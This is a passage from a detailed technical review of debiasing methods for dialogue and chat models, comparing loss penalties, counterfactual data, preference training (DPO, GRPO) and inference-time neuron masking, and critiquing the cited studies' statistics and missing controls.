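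These figures suggest that the final training on the tracking task failed, not that debiasing gradually weakened the models' abilities. A comparison of the two studies supports this inference, since LMD for race and ADD for gender collapsed in 2021 but scored 94.2 and 94.6 in 2024. ADD had only a small effect on measured age bias, although Zhao and colleagues speculate that it was "too violent" for this kind of bias, which they consider more implicit than others.

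All three collapses happened after a penalty, so penalties may leave a model harder to train, but the evidence is weak. The two studies tested 25 models with penalties and 15 with changed data. If three collapses occurred at random among these 40 models, all three would be in the penalty group about 23 per cent of the time. Repeating the training with different random seeds would show whether the collapses recur.

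Two smaller drops in the 2021 results don't fit the always-"yes" pattern. F1 fell to 88.1 with HD for Muslims and Christians, and to 91.1 with ADD for race. These could be real losses or poor training runs. State tracking was the only quality test in the 2024 study, so its claim to preserve performance doesn't cover the debiased models' replies.

### Replies and human ratings in two Chinese models

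*CHBias* (2023) has much fuller results on replies. Zhao and colleagues tested CDial-GPT (104 million parameters) and EVA2.0 (300 million) on separate sets of ordinary conversations. Three graduate students also rated samples of 100 replies. A reply scored 0 if it was ungrammatical, not fluent or irrelevant, 1 if it was acceptable, and 2 if it was also informative. The table averages each method's results over the four types of bias, and "failing" replies are those that scored 0:

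| Method | CDial-GPT: BLEU-4 | CDial-GPT: Distinct-2 | CDial-GPT: failing | EVA2.0: BLEU-4 | EVA2.0: Distinct-4 | EVA2.0: failing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.15 | 14.4 | 21.0% | 4.31 | 74.2 | 18.0% |
| LMD | 0.83 | 13.6 | 29.5% | 3.56 | 74.9 | 28.3% |
| ADD | 0.80 | 13.1 | 32.5% | 4.01 | 74.8 | 28.3% |
| HD | 0.86 | 12.6 | 33.0% | 2.99 | 73.8 | 26.3% |
| CADA | 0.57 | 10.9 | 28.8% | 3.81 | 74.5 | 24.3% |
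| CTDA | 0.54 | 10.5 | 25.8% | 3.80 | 74.4 | 25.3% |

On CDial-GPT, BLEU-4 fell from 1.15 to an average of about 0.83 with the three penalties (a 28 per cent loss) and 0.55 with the two kinds of swapped data (a 52 per cent loss). BLEU-4 scores this low depend on a small number of matching four-word runs, but BLEU-2, which counts shorter runs, also fell further with swapped data (from 4.12 to 2.81) than with penalties (to about 3.48). Swapped data also made the replies more repetitive, mainly in the models debiased for orientation and appearance, where Distinct-2 dropped from 14.4 to between 7.4 and 8.4.

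The order reverses on EVA2.0, where BLEU-4 fell from 4.31 to about 3.52 with penalties and 3.81 with swapped data. Distinct-4 barely changed. The reversal depends on HD, since the other two penalties average 3.78, almost the same as the data methods. ADD had the smallest drop in BLEU-4 of any method. These results give no reason to expect that either approach generally does less damage to dialogue quality.

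Zhao and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the methods "do not significantly affect the dialogue performances of the models". The two CDial-GPT examples in their text don't match their table:

- The text gives a BLEU score of 0.96 for ADD on gender, but the table has 0.82. The 0.96 is the score for orientation.
- The text says that LMD reduced Distinct-2 by only 0.01 for gender. In the table it fell by 0.71, from 14.43 to 13.72. For orientation, it rose by 0.01.

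Some entries also differ between the main tables and the appendix. For example, Distinct-2 for ADD on appearance is 11.31 in the main tables and 13.11 in the appendix. Using the appendix figure would raise ADD's average in the table above from 13.1 to 13.5.

The measured loss in quality also depends on the score used. One of the study's other scores compares the average embedding of the words in a reply with that of a human reply. For CTDA on appearance, this score was 84.79, slightly above the original's 84.72, although BLEU-4 fell from 1.15 to 0.39. Averaging the embeddings discards word order and much of the detail, so this score is probably too crude to show the loss.

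Few studies in this field use human ratings, but in the LIGHT experiments, people found the debiased model about as engaging as the original. In *CHBias*, the share of failing replies rose in 38 of the 40 debiased models. The average rise was about 9 percentage points for CDial-GPT and 8 for EVA2.0. *CHBias* nevertheless describes damage to the models' dialogue as rare.

The 38 increases aren't independent evidence, because 20 debiased models share each baseline of 100 replies. If the original model's sampled replies happened to be unusually good, every comparison with them would look bad. Even allowing for this, the average rise is slightly more than twice its standard error for each model, assuming the replies are independent. Quality therefore probably fell, but the size of the fall is uncertain.

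The ratings also differ from BLEU on which approach harmed CDial-GPT more. About 32 per cent of its replies were rated as failures after training with a penalty, and 27 per cent after training with swapped data. For EVA2.0, the figures were 28 and 25 per cent. The ratings should count for more here because BLEU can give good replies low scores, but the differences are small.

### The missing control

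Neither the Reddit study nor the two studies by Zhao and colleagues included a copy of the original model trained on the same text without debiasing, so a fall in quality could come from either the debiasing or the extra training.

The extra training on several hundred Reddit phrases could easily make a model worse at ordinary conversation, with or without the penalty. Many of the phrases are fragments, cut to seven words on either side of a target term, and almost all are insults or stereotypes.

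The missing copy also makes penalties hard to compare with swapped data. In *CHBias*, the data methods doubled the number of training posts, so two passes at the same batch size meant twice as many updates. That might explain some of the larger drops in BLEU that these methods caused on CDial-GPT. In the Reddit study, the ordinary loss had a weight of at most 0.01 in the penalty models and full weight in CDA, so CDA trained the model more strongly to imitate the insults.

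Meade, Poole-Dayan and Reddy (2021), in *An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques*, provide a partial control. They tested five methods, none of them a loss penalty, on four language models, including the smallest GPT-2 (about 120 million parameters). For CDA, they trained GPT-2 further on Wikipedia sentences with swapped terms. For Dropout, they trained it further on Wikipedia sentences without swaps and randomly switched off more of the network during training. SentenceDebias removes a bias direction from the trained model's representations without further training.

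| GPT-2 version | Perplexity | Language understanding (GLUE) | StereoSet, gender (50 is ideal) | StereoSet, race (50 is ideal) | CrowS-Pairs, religion (50 is ideal) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 30.2 | 73.0 | 62.7 | 58.9 | 62.9 |
| CDA | 35.3 | 74.2 | 64.0 | 57.3 | 51.4 |
| Dropout | 37.4 | 73.2 | 63.4 | 57.5 | 52.4 |
| SentenceDebias | 65.5 | 72.6 | 56.1 | 56.4 | 35.2 |

CDA and Dropout had very similar effects, even though Dropout involved no swapping. In eight of the study's nine combinations of bias test and bias type, the two methods moved GPT-2's score in the same direction. This suggests that the extra training on Wikipedia caused much of CDA's apparent effect, including both the rise in perplexity and the reduction in religious bias. Dropout isn't a perfect control, because switching off parts of the network has effects of its own.

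The survey also shows why a bias score should be read together with a quality score. A model that chose between sentences at random would get a perfect stereotype score of 50, so a method can appear to remove bias by making the model worse at language. Meade and colleagues found that bias scores often improved while language ability declined, which made it hard to tell whether the debiasing had worked.

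These losses mostly did not show up in scores on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks. SentenceDebias more than doubled GPT-2's perplexity but lowered its GLUE score by only 0.4 points. Meade and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on each task lets the model relearn what the task requires. This could also explain LMD's normal BLEU scores in the Reddit study.

### Quality tests on larger models

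Later studies still rely heavily on tests like GLUE. Shrestha and Srinivasan found in 2025 that their penalty left BERT-base's average GLUE score at 0.82, but they had fine-tuned the model on each task before testing. The stable average that Lan and colleagues reported for Llama 2 in 2026 is stronger evidence because they tested the model without fine-tuning, so it could not relearn.

In *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025) tested four debiasing methods on ten models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They measured coherence by how often a model ranks a meaningful next sentence above an unrelated one. Averaged over the methods, coherence fell in seven of the ten models, and the smaller models generally lost more.

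Of the four methods, only BiasEdit trains with a debiasing loss. It combines a loss that equalises the probabilities of stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences with one meant to preserve the model's other predictions. BiasEdit lowered the targeted stereotype score in 72.5 per cent of runs, more than any other method, but its results varied the most. In one run, coherence on another type of bias fell by more than 20 per cent. Liu and colleagues also report that BiasEdit significantly lowered the language scores of all the models they tested in 2025. Their own method, BiasUnlearn, changed those scores by 0.2 to 1.42 points.

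Chand and colleagues judge overall success with a score that combines coherence and bias:

combined score = coherence × min(stereotype score, 100 − stereotype score) / 50

Debiasing significantly improved this score for the targeted bias in only 20.6 per cent of cases. The score can also rise when quality falls. For example, a model with a coherence of 90 and a stereotype score of 60 gets a combined score of 72. If debiasing lowers its coherence to 80 and its stereotype score to 52, the combined score rises to 76.8, even though the model now chooses an unrelated sentence twice as often. Developers should therefore look at coherence and the stereotype score separately.

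*BiasFreeBench* (Xu et al., 2025) has the best figures for data debiasing in larger models. Fine-tuning four chat models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on anti-stereotypical responses changed their accuracy by less than half a point on yes-or-no reading questions and by at most two points on questions about cause and effect. Another method trains a copy of the model on biased responses and then subtracts what the copy learned. It lowered accuracy by 11 to 23 points on the reading questions and by up to 34 points on the cause-and-effect questions. The 34-point drop was in Llama 3.1, which fell from 94 to 60 per cent on questions with two options.

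In the same study, anti-stereotypical fine-tuning therefore did little harm but also did little to reduce bias. In 2026, Raj and colleagues reported a better balance for models that revise their own answers, with average bias as low as 2 per cent at 90 per cent accuracy on reasoning tests. None of these tests measures whether a model has become duller in conversation or worse at following instructions.

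One way to limit the damage to dialogue quality is to keep training on ordinary conversation during debiasing. Liu and colleagues did this with Debiased-Chat, but their experiment doesn't show how much it helped.

### Computing, retraining and data

A single debiasing run takes little compute for a small model. In the Reddit study, a run made two passes over 720 phrases for most types of bias, or 1,440 phrases with CDA. LMD adds little work per step because it compares probabilities the model has already computed.

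Searching for a good penalty weight takes far more computation. Trying all 54 combinations of settings in that study, for one penalty and one type of bias, means processing about 78,000 phrases, 27 times the 2,880 in a single CDA run. However, CDA might also benefit from a search. Penalties on whole replies take even more computation if the model has to write replies during training.

Swapping adds more training time as the number of groups and the size of the dataset grow. With four racial groups, each of the 1,120 training phrases in the 2024 study needs three swapped copies, for a total of 4,480, and Zhao and colleagues also trained these models for longer. That is still a small dataset. The 2020 Twitter experiment trained a model from scratch, and CDA increased its data by 63 per cent, so each pass takes correspondingly longer.

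Larger models need better hardware, but not necessarily much of it. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned their chat models on two graphics cards with 48 gigabytes of memory each, making 20 passes over 8,497 examples. They reduced the hardware needed by training a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. The subtraction method, which retrains every parameter, needed eight 80-gigabyte cards. Prompting a model to avoid bias requires no training, but it adds computation to every reply, and some methods have the model answer twice.

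Collecting examples can take more work than computation. Barikeri and colleagues had people label nearly 12,000 Reddit comments to obtain about 6,900 biased phrases. *CHBias* retrieved 64,900 posts and kept 4,800. This work gives neither approach an advantage, because the penalties and the swapped data used the same examples.

Developers also have to repeat the debiasing for each new base model, and the results on CDial-GPT and EVA2.0 suggest that the best method and settings may change with the model. All three small-model studies made a separate model for each type of bias, but a real chatbot would need one model that handles them all. Barikeri and colleagues expect that developers could apply HD or CDA several times without harming dialogue. They didn't test this, and the losses on CDial-GPT after a single round make it doubtful. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge in their 2024 paper that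 their methods reduce only one type of bias at a time and may increase another.

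## Reducing bias in chat models through preference training

In the last stage of their training, current chat models learn from judgements of their responses, a stage the small dialogue models never had. Developers can try to reduce bias by including judgements about bias. According to *Efficiency vs. Alignment* (2025), the most common methods for training conversational models after pretraining are supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate good responses, and direct preference optimisation (DPO), in which it learns from pairs of better and worse responses.

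### Rewards, pairs and the DPO loss

The older approach starts with a reward model, which scores responses. Its training data are prompts with a better and a worse response, and its loss is:

reward loss = −ln σ(score of better response − score of worse response), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

If the scores are 2 and 1, the loss is 0.31. The chat model then writes its own responses, and training tries to maximise:

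average score − β × KL(chat model, reference model)

The reference model is a frozen copy of the chat model from before this stage. The second term keeps the chat model from diverging too far from this copy as training raises its scores.

DPO doesn't need a separate reward model. It treats β × ln(p / p_ref) as the score of a response, where p is the probability the chat model gives the whole response and p_ref is the probability from the reference model. Putting this into the reward loss gives:

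DPO loss = −ln σ(β × [ln(p(better) / p_ref(better)) − ln(p(worse) / p_ref(worse))])

In *BiasFreeBench*, Xu and colleagues give this example of a pair. The prompt is "The physicist was getting ready to go to work." The better response is "She is a young woman with perfect vision", and the worse one is "He is an older white male with glasses". Suppose the reference model gives them probabilities of 1 and 4 in a million. With β at 0.1, a common setting, the loss changes like this:

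| Stage | Better response (per million) | Worse response (per million) | Difference in brackets | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Better rises, worse falls | 2 | 1 | 2.08 | 0.595 |
| Both fall | 0.5 | 0.25 | 2.08 | 0.595 |
| Worse nearly disappears | 2 | 0.002 | 8.29 | 0.362 |

The second and third rows have the same loss because the loss depends only on how the better response's probability changes relative to the worse one's. DPO can therefore reduce its loss while making the better response less likely, which shifts probability to other responses that nobody judged.

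The last row shows that the loss keeps falling after the model already prefers the female physicist. This explains the risk of overcorrection that Liu and colleagues found with Llama 3.

### Does DPO change the data or the loss?

I think direct preference optimization (DPO) is closer to debiasing the data than to adding a bias penalty, because the definition of bias is entirely in the preference pairs. Fine-tuning on only the better response in each pair would be data debiasing. DPO also uses the worse responses, and its loss makes them less likely relative to the better ones. This resembles a bias penalty, but nothing in the loss measures a difference between groups. The same loss would train a model to be more polite, or more prejudiced, if someone chose the pairs differently.

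Other models often choose the preference pairs used in training. For *BiasFilter* (2025), researchers had five language models respond to prompts about religion, gender, age and race, and GPT-4 scored each response for stereotyping. The response with the lowest bias score became the preferred one in a pair, and the response with the highest became the rejected one. After a second check by GPT-4, they had 2,301 pairs for text continuation and 1,894 for conversation. If GPT-4 misses a kind of stereotype, these pairs can't teach a model to avoid it.

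A true bias penalty can be added one step earlier, in the reward model. Choi and colleagues add a term to the reward loss that grows when the reward model's average probability of agreeing with the human choice differs between groups. Training raises the penalty's weight while the gap is too large. Developers can name a characteristic that may legitimately affect the answer, so an educational chatbot could adapt to a student's age but not gender. One weakness is that if annotators favoured stereotyped answers about every group, a reward model could agree with them equally often across groups and avoid the penalty.

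### Learning from the model's own responses

DPO usually works from a fixed set of responses. Reddy, Yang and Zhai (2026), in *BiasGRPO*, tested an alternative called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which the model writes several responses to each prompt and learns from their scores. Each response gets an "advantage":

advantage = (score − average score of the group) / standard deviation of the group

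If four responses score 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.6, the average is 0.35 and the standard deviation 0.15, so the advantages are −1, −0.33, −0.33 and 1.67. Training makes the last response more likely even if all four are biased, which is useful for prompts that nearly always draw a biased reply. But scores of 0.80, 0.81, 0.81 and 0.84 give the same advantages, so a small error in the reward model's scores can have as much influence as a real difference.

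The researchers trained Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter Microsoft model, on about 21,000 prompts. GRPO beat a variant of DPO and an older reward method, PPO, on all three bias tests, and the model's score on a test of common misconceptions rose. However, some of the reward model's training sentences came from one of the three bias tests. Language models also labelled all the training sentences, and the reward model's scores had a correlation of only 0.47 with an outside measure of attacks on identity groups.

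*Multi-Reward GRPO Fine-Tuning for De-biasing Large Language Models* (2025) reports that fairness rose from 0.74 to 0.93 for Llama 3.1, using data on discrimination in Chinese contexts. Neither experiment included a comparison with plain fine-tuning on unbiased text.

### Preference training against plain fine-tuning

Xu and colleagues made that comparison with DPO. For each of the six chat models that they fine-tuned on anti-stereotypical responses, they also trained a fresh copy with DPO on the same responses plus their stereotypical counterparts. The table gives the percentage of unbiased final replies in five-turn conversations:

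| Model | Original | Fine-tuning | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 76.8 | 82.1 | 82.5 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 73.3 | 78.7 | 82.1 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 58.8 | 65.7 | 59.6 |
| DeepSeek chat, 7 billion | 66.6 | 68.5 | 71.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Llama, 8 billion | 77.8 | 71.7 | 85.7 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 79.9 | 81.9 | 83.3 |

DPO did better than fine-tuning on five of the six models, with an average gain of 5.2 points against 2.6. It also did better on five of six models in the test with questions about two people. The researchers checked general ability in four models, and DPO changed accuracy by at most two points.

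Preference training can make a model more biased even when it aims to make the model safe. Xu and colleagues also tried Safe RLHF, which trains one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm. It lowered the share of unbiased answers to the two-person questions in all four models tested. In Mistral, the share fell from 81 to 47 per cent. The researchers suspect that the helpfulness score rewarded decisive answers, even though the right answer was that the question gave too little information.

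Mahesh (2025), in *Compositional Bias Control in Large Language Models*, found that fine-tuning worked far better than DPO on one task. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 had to complete sentences such as "The nurse was", and a completion passed if it included both an assertive trait, such as "confident", and a caring one, such as "supportive". After fine-tuning on 750 balanced sentences, 99.9 per cent of completions passed. After DPO on 750 pairs of balanced and unbalanced sentences, fewer than 5 per cent passed, and two thirds contained neither kind of trait.

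Mahesh's conclusion that preferences can't teach a model to combine two requirements seems too strong. Fine-tuning used a learning rate four times as high, and its examples came from 18 templates that the model could largely imitate. A simpler explanation is also that the DPO loss can fall while both responses become less likely. Still, the result is a good reason to use fine-tuning when a reply must contain something specific, perhaps followed by DPO to discourage particular faults.

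### Effects on other types of bias

Xu and colleagues found that training on gender examples carried over to other biases, but this transfer is not guaranteed. In *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026) used DPO to train three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on 7,694 gender pairs from BBQ. Xu and colleagues took their two-person questions from the same multiple-choice set. The text gives the answer in half the questions, and in the other half the right choice is "not answerable" or similar.

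Average accuracy across nine characteristics rose by 14.5 points for Mistral, 7.6 for Llama 3.1 and 3.7 for Qwen2.5. But on unanswerable questions about physical appearance, all three models became significantly less accurate. Llama also got worse on unanswerable questions about sexual orientation and disability. Some of Mistral's overall gain came from learning to reply with a single letter, as the test required.

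Paraschou and colleagues accept only the neutral choice on these questions, and this stricter scoring may explain part of the disagreement. The gender training also included answerable questions, where naming a person was correct, and this could have made the models more likely to name someone when they shouldn't.

There is some evidence that DPO reduces bias even when the prompt is biased. *Evaluating the Effect of Retrieval Augmentation on Social Biases* (2025) describes DPO on GenderAlign, a set of 8,000 dialogues with less biased and more biased replies. The training reduced gender bias in three models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, including when the retrieval system added stereotyped documents to the prompt.

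### Bias triggered by a user's profile

Many chat assistants now store facts about their users and add them to the prompt. Because these facts describe the user rather than the model's persona, they can bias how the model treats that user. Balancing the model's own personas wouldn't necessarily remove this bias.

Fang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Personalization Trap*, tested this with a standard exam in understanding emotions. One question says that Kevin unexpectedly gets a promotion and asks what he is most likely to feel. The correct answer is joy, and it shouldn't depend on who is asking. Nine annotators helped to remove questions whose answers might reasonably vary with a person's background, which left 33. The researchers then wrote an advantaged and a disadvantaged version of each of 30 user profiles, differing in things like wealth, family and connections, and put them in the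 system prompts of 15 models. These are some of the accuracy scores:

| Model | No profile | Advantaged user | Disadvantaged user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90.9% | 80.1% | 77.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.9% | 81.6% | 76.6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 78.6% | 76.0% | 70.8% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 63.6% | 58.7% | 65.6% |

Seven models showed a significant gap in accuracy between advantaged and disadvantaged users. Six were more accurate for advantaged users, and Qwen2.5 was more accurate for disadvantaged ones. For Claude, adding any profile reduced accuracy more than changing which profile was used.

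A second experiment used 81 profiles that combined gender, age, religion and ethnicity. Several models were less accurate for Muslim, non-binary or older users, but the direction of the gap varied by model. DeepSeek-R1 did better with Christian profiles than Muslim ones, while the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 did much better with Muslim and non-binary profiles. Differences by age and gender also appeared when users asked for emotional advice.

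### Training models to ignore the profile

Fang and colleagues then built pairs to teach models when a profile is irrelevant:

1. They took 5,000 general questions and attached a random user profile to each.
2. A model wrote five responses to each question. For three of them, its instructions were to check whether the profile mattered and state that it didn't.
3. Another model judged whether each response was correct, whether the profile had influenced it, and whether it said the profile was irrelevant.
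4. The better response had to pass all three checks. The worse response had to be incorrect, and only some of the worse responses showed influence from the profile.
5. A reward model discarded pairs unless it scored the better response above zero and the worse one below zero, by a sufficient margin. About 20 per cent of the pairs remained.

They used 500 of these examples to train two small models with DPO. The gap is accuracy for advantaged users minus accuracy for disadvantaged ones:

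| Model | Gap | Emotion test with profiles | General knowledge (MMLU) | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | 5.5 | 53.3% | 55.7% | 59.5% |
| After DPO | −2.3 | 63.7% | 62.4% | 55.4% |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 1.7 | 59.1% | 59.6% | 60.9% |
| After DPO | 0.4 | 60.3% | 66.4% | 58.8% |

The gap shrank in both models, but in Gemma it reversed, so disadvantaged users got the more accurate answers. The researchers call the results preliminary and give no margins of error. With only 33 questions, the reversal could be noise.

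It's also hard to tell what the models learned from the pairs. Every better response was correct and every worse one incorrect, so DPO trained the models to answer correctly as well as to ignore profiles. The researchers suggest that ignoring irrelevant details may have improved general reasoning, but training on correct answers is a simpler explanation for the higher knowledge scores. Comparing DPO with fine-tuning on the better responses alone would have helped.

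The fall in instruction following, by 4.1 and 2.1 points, is a more practical concern. All the better responses state that the profile is irrelevant, so a model could learn to ignore profiles even when they matter. For example, a user who has told an assistant about a nut allergy wants it to use that fact when suggesting recipes. The researchers didn't test questions where the profile should change the answer.

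### User names in ChatGPT

The largest study of bias towards users is OpenAI's *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024). The researchers took the opening messages of real ChatGPT conversations and generated new responses as if the user had a different name. GPT-4o then compared pairs of responses, one for a typically female name and one for a typically male name, without being told which was which.

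Responses vary at random, so some pairs will look stereotyped by accident. If a model suggests teaching or engineering projects with equal probability to everyone, a quarter of the pairs will have teaching for the woman and engineering for the man. Another quarter will have the reverse. The researchers therefore subtract:

net stereotype rate = rate of stereotyped pairs − rate of reversed pairs

This rate was below 0.1 per cent for a random sample of conversations in every model tested, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to o1-preview. It was higher for open-ended tasks. When users asked for a story, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate was above 2 per cent, while the newer models stayed below 1 per cent. The researchers found no significant difference in the quality of responses by gender or race.

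They also compared four models after supervised fine-tuning and again after reinforcement learning, the stage that uses rewards. On tasks chosen because they showed bias, the final models' stereotype rates were about a fifth as high as those of the earlier versions (slope 0.21, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.17 to 0.24).

This is the best evidence that preference training reduces bias in widely used chatbots, but it doesn't isolate the cause. The researchers acknowledge that other changes after fine-tuning may have contributed. Some of the improvement may also come from better answers in general, because a user's name has little effect when a model reliably answers correctly. For example, when asked "What is 44:4", the earlier GPT-4o mini told "Melissa" about a ratio of adults to infants and "Anthony" about chromosomes and genetic algorithms. The final model told both that 44 divided by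 4 is 11.

The study covers only first messages in English and only the bias that a name can trigger. GPT-4o's ratings matched human ratings closely for gender (a correlation of 0.86) but less well for race, where correlations ranged from 0.34 to 0.75. OpenAI has since replaced these models.

Stereotype rates also depend on how the system presents a name to the model. For GPT-4o mini, they were about twice as high when the name came from ChatGPT's memory feature as when it came from the user's custom instructions. The prompt for custom instructions includes a statement that the profile is irrelevant to 99 per cent of requests, which may partly explain the difference.

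### Bias that builds up over a conversation

A model that refuses a biased question asked on its own may still go along with it after several turns of hints, because each reply is based on all the earlier messages and replies. Nadeem, Dras and Naseem (2025), in *Fairness Evaluation and Inference Level Mitigation in LLMs*, found that bias scores tended to rise in later turns. Xu and colleagues' results suggest that training on single responses helps somewhat, since DPO improved the last of five replies in all six models.

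Nadeem and colleagues propose changing the model's activity during the conversation instead of retraining it. Their method works in four stages:

1. Other language models score the conversation for bias.
2. The method traces this score back to individual neurons, the units inside the network. It separates neurons that respond to the current message from those that carry bias over from earlier turns.
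3. A probe estimates how strongly biased ideas persist from one turn to the next.
4. While the model writes, the method weakens the selected neurons according to both scores. It can restore them when the bias has gone.

The researchers compared this masking with four other methods that leave the model's training unchanged. The table gives the percentage of biased responses from a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model in multi-turn conversations. The first column averages six kinds of conversation, and the others show three of them:

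| Method | Average | Later turns refer back to earlier ones | Negative feedback | Jailbreak attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.8 | 42.1 | 67.0 | 22.5 |
| Prompting | 35.6 | 30.3 | 50.2 | 35.2 |
| Output filtering | 40.3 | 47.4 | 48.7 | 34.1 |
| Steering vectors | 35.8 | 32.3 | 45.2 | 42.5 |
| Permanent neuron removal | 32.6 | 37.0 | 35.8 | 22.0 |
| Masking | 23.0 | 21.1 | 19.1 | 29.4 |

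Masking nearly halved the model's average bias but increased bias in jailbreak conversations, where users try to talk the model out of its safeguards. The paper's claim that masking reduces bias across all task types is therefore wrong for this model. In a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model, masking reduced age bias from 38.3 to 23.4 per cent and gender bias from 33.0 to 26.4 per cent.

The argument for masking neurons temporarily instead of removing them permanently is that the same neuron can contribute to a stereotype in one conversation and to useful knowledge in another. The model scored 0.93 for knowledge and 0.90 for coherence with masking, compared with 0.61 and 0.65 with permanent removal.

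However, the published formula doesn't match this description. It multiplies each selected neuron's activity by σ(bias score + 0.8 × persistence score). If both scores are 0, the neuron keeps half its activity, and if both are 1, it keeps 86 per cent. As printed, the method would therefore suppress neurons least when bias is greatest. The sign may be wrong only in the paper and not in the experiment, but anyone reusing the method should check.

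### When retraining is too costly

Changes at inference, when the model is already in use, suit developers who can't afford to retrain a large model or who need to respond quickly to a newly discovered bias. Developers can also undo these changes at once if the replies get worse. But masking requires access to the model's internal activity, so a company that only sends prompts to another developer's model can't use it. Masking also adds computation to every reply, and its success depends on how well a judge detects bias as the conversation develops.

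Prompting needs no such access. When Xu and colleagues told seven models to reason step by step about avoiding bias, at least 94 per cent of the final replies in five-turn conversations were unbiased. DPO achieved a lower share in all six models it was tested on. Their scoring counts a refusal as unbiased, though, so the prompting figure doesn't show how often the user got a useful answer. Prompting was much less effective in the masking experiment, which used different instructions. A developer who relies on a prompt therefore has to test that exact wording, in conversations long enough for earlier turns to weaken its effect.
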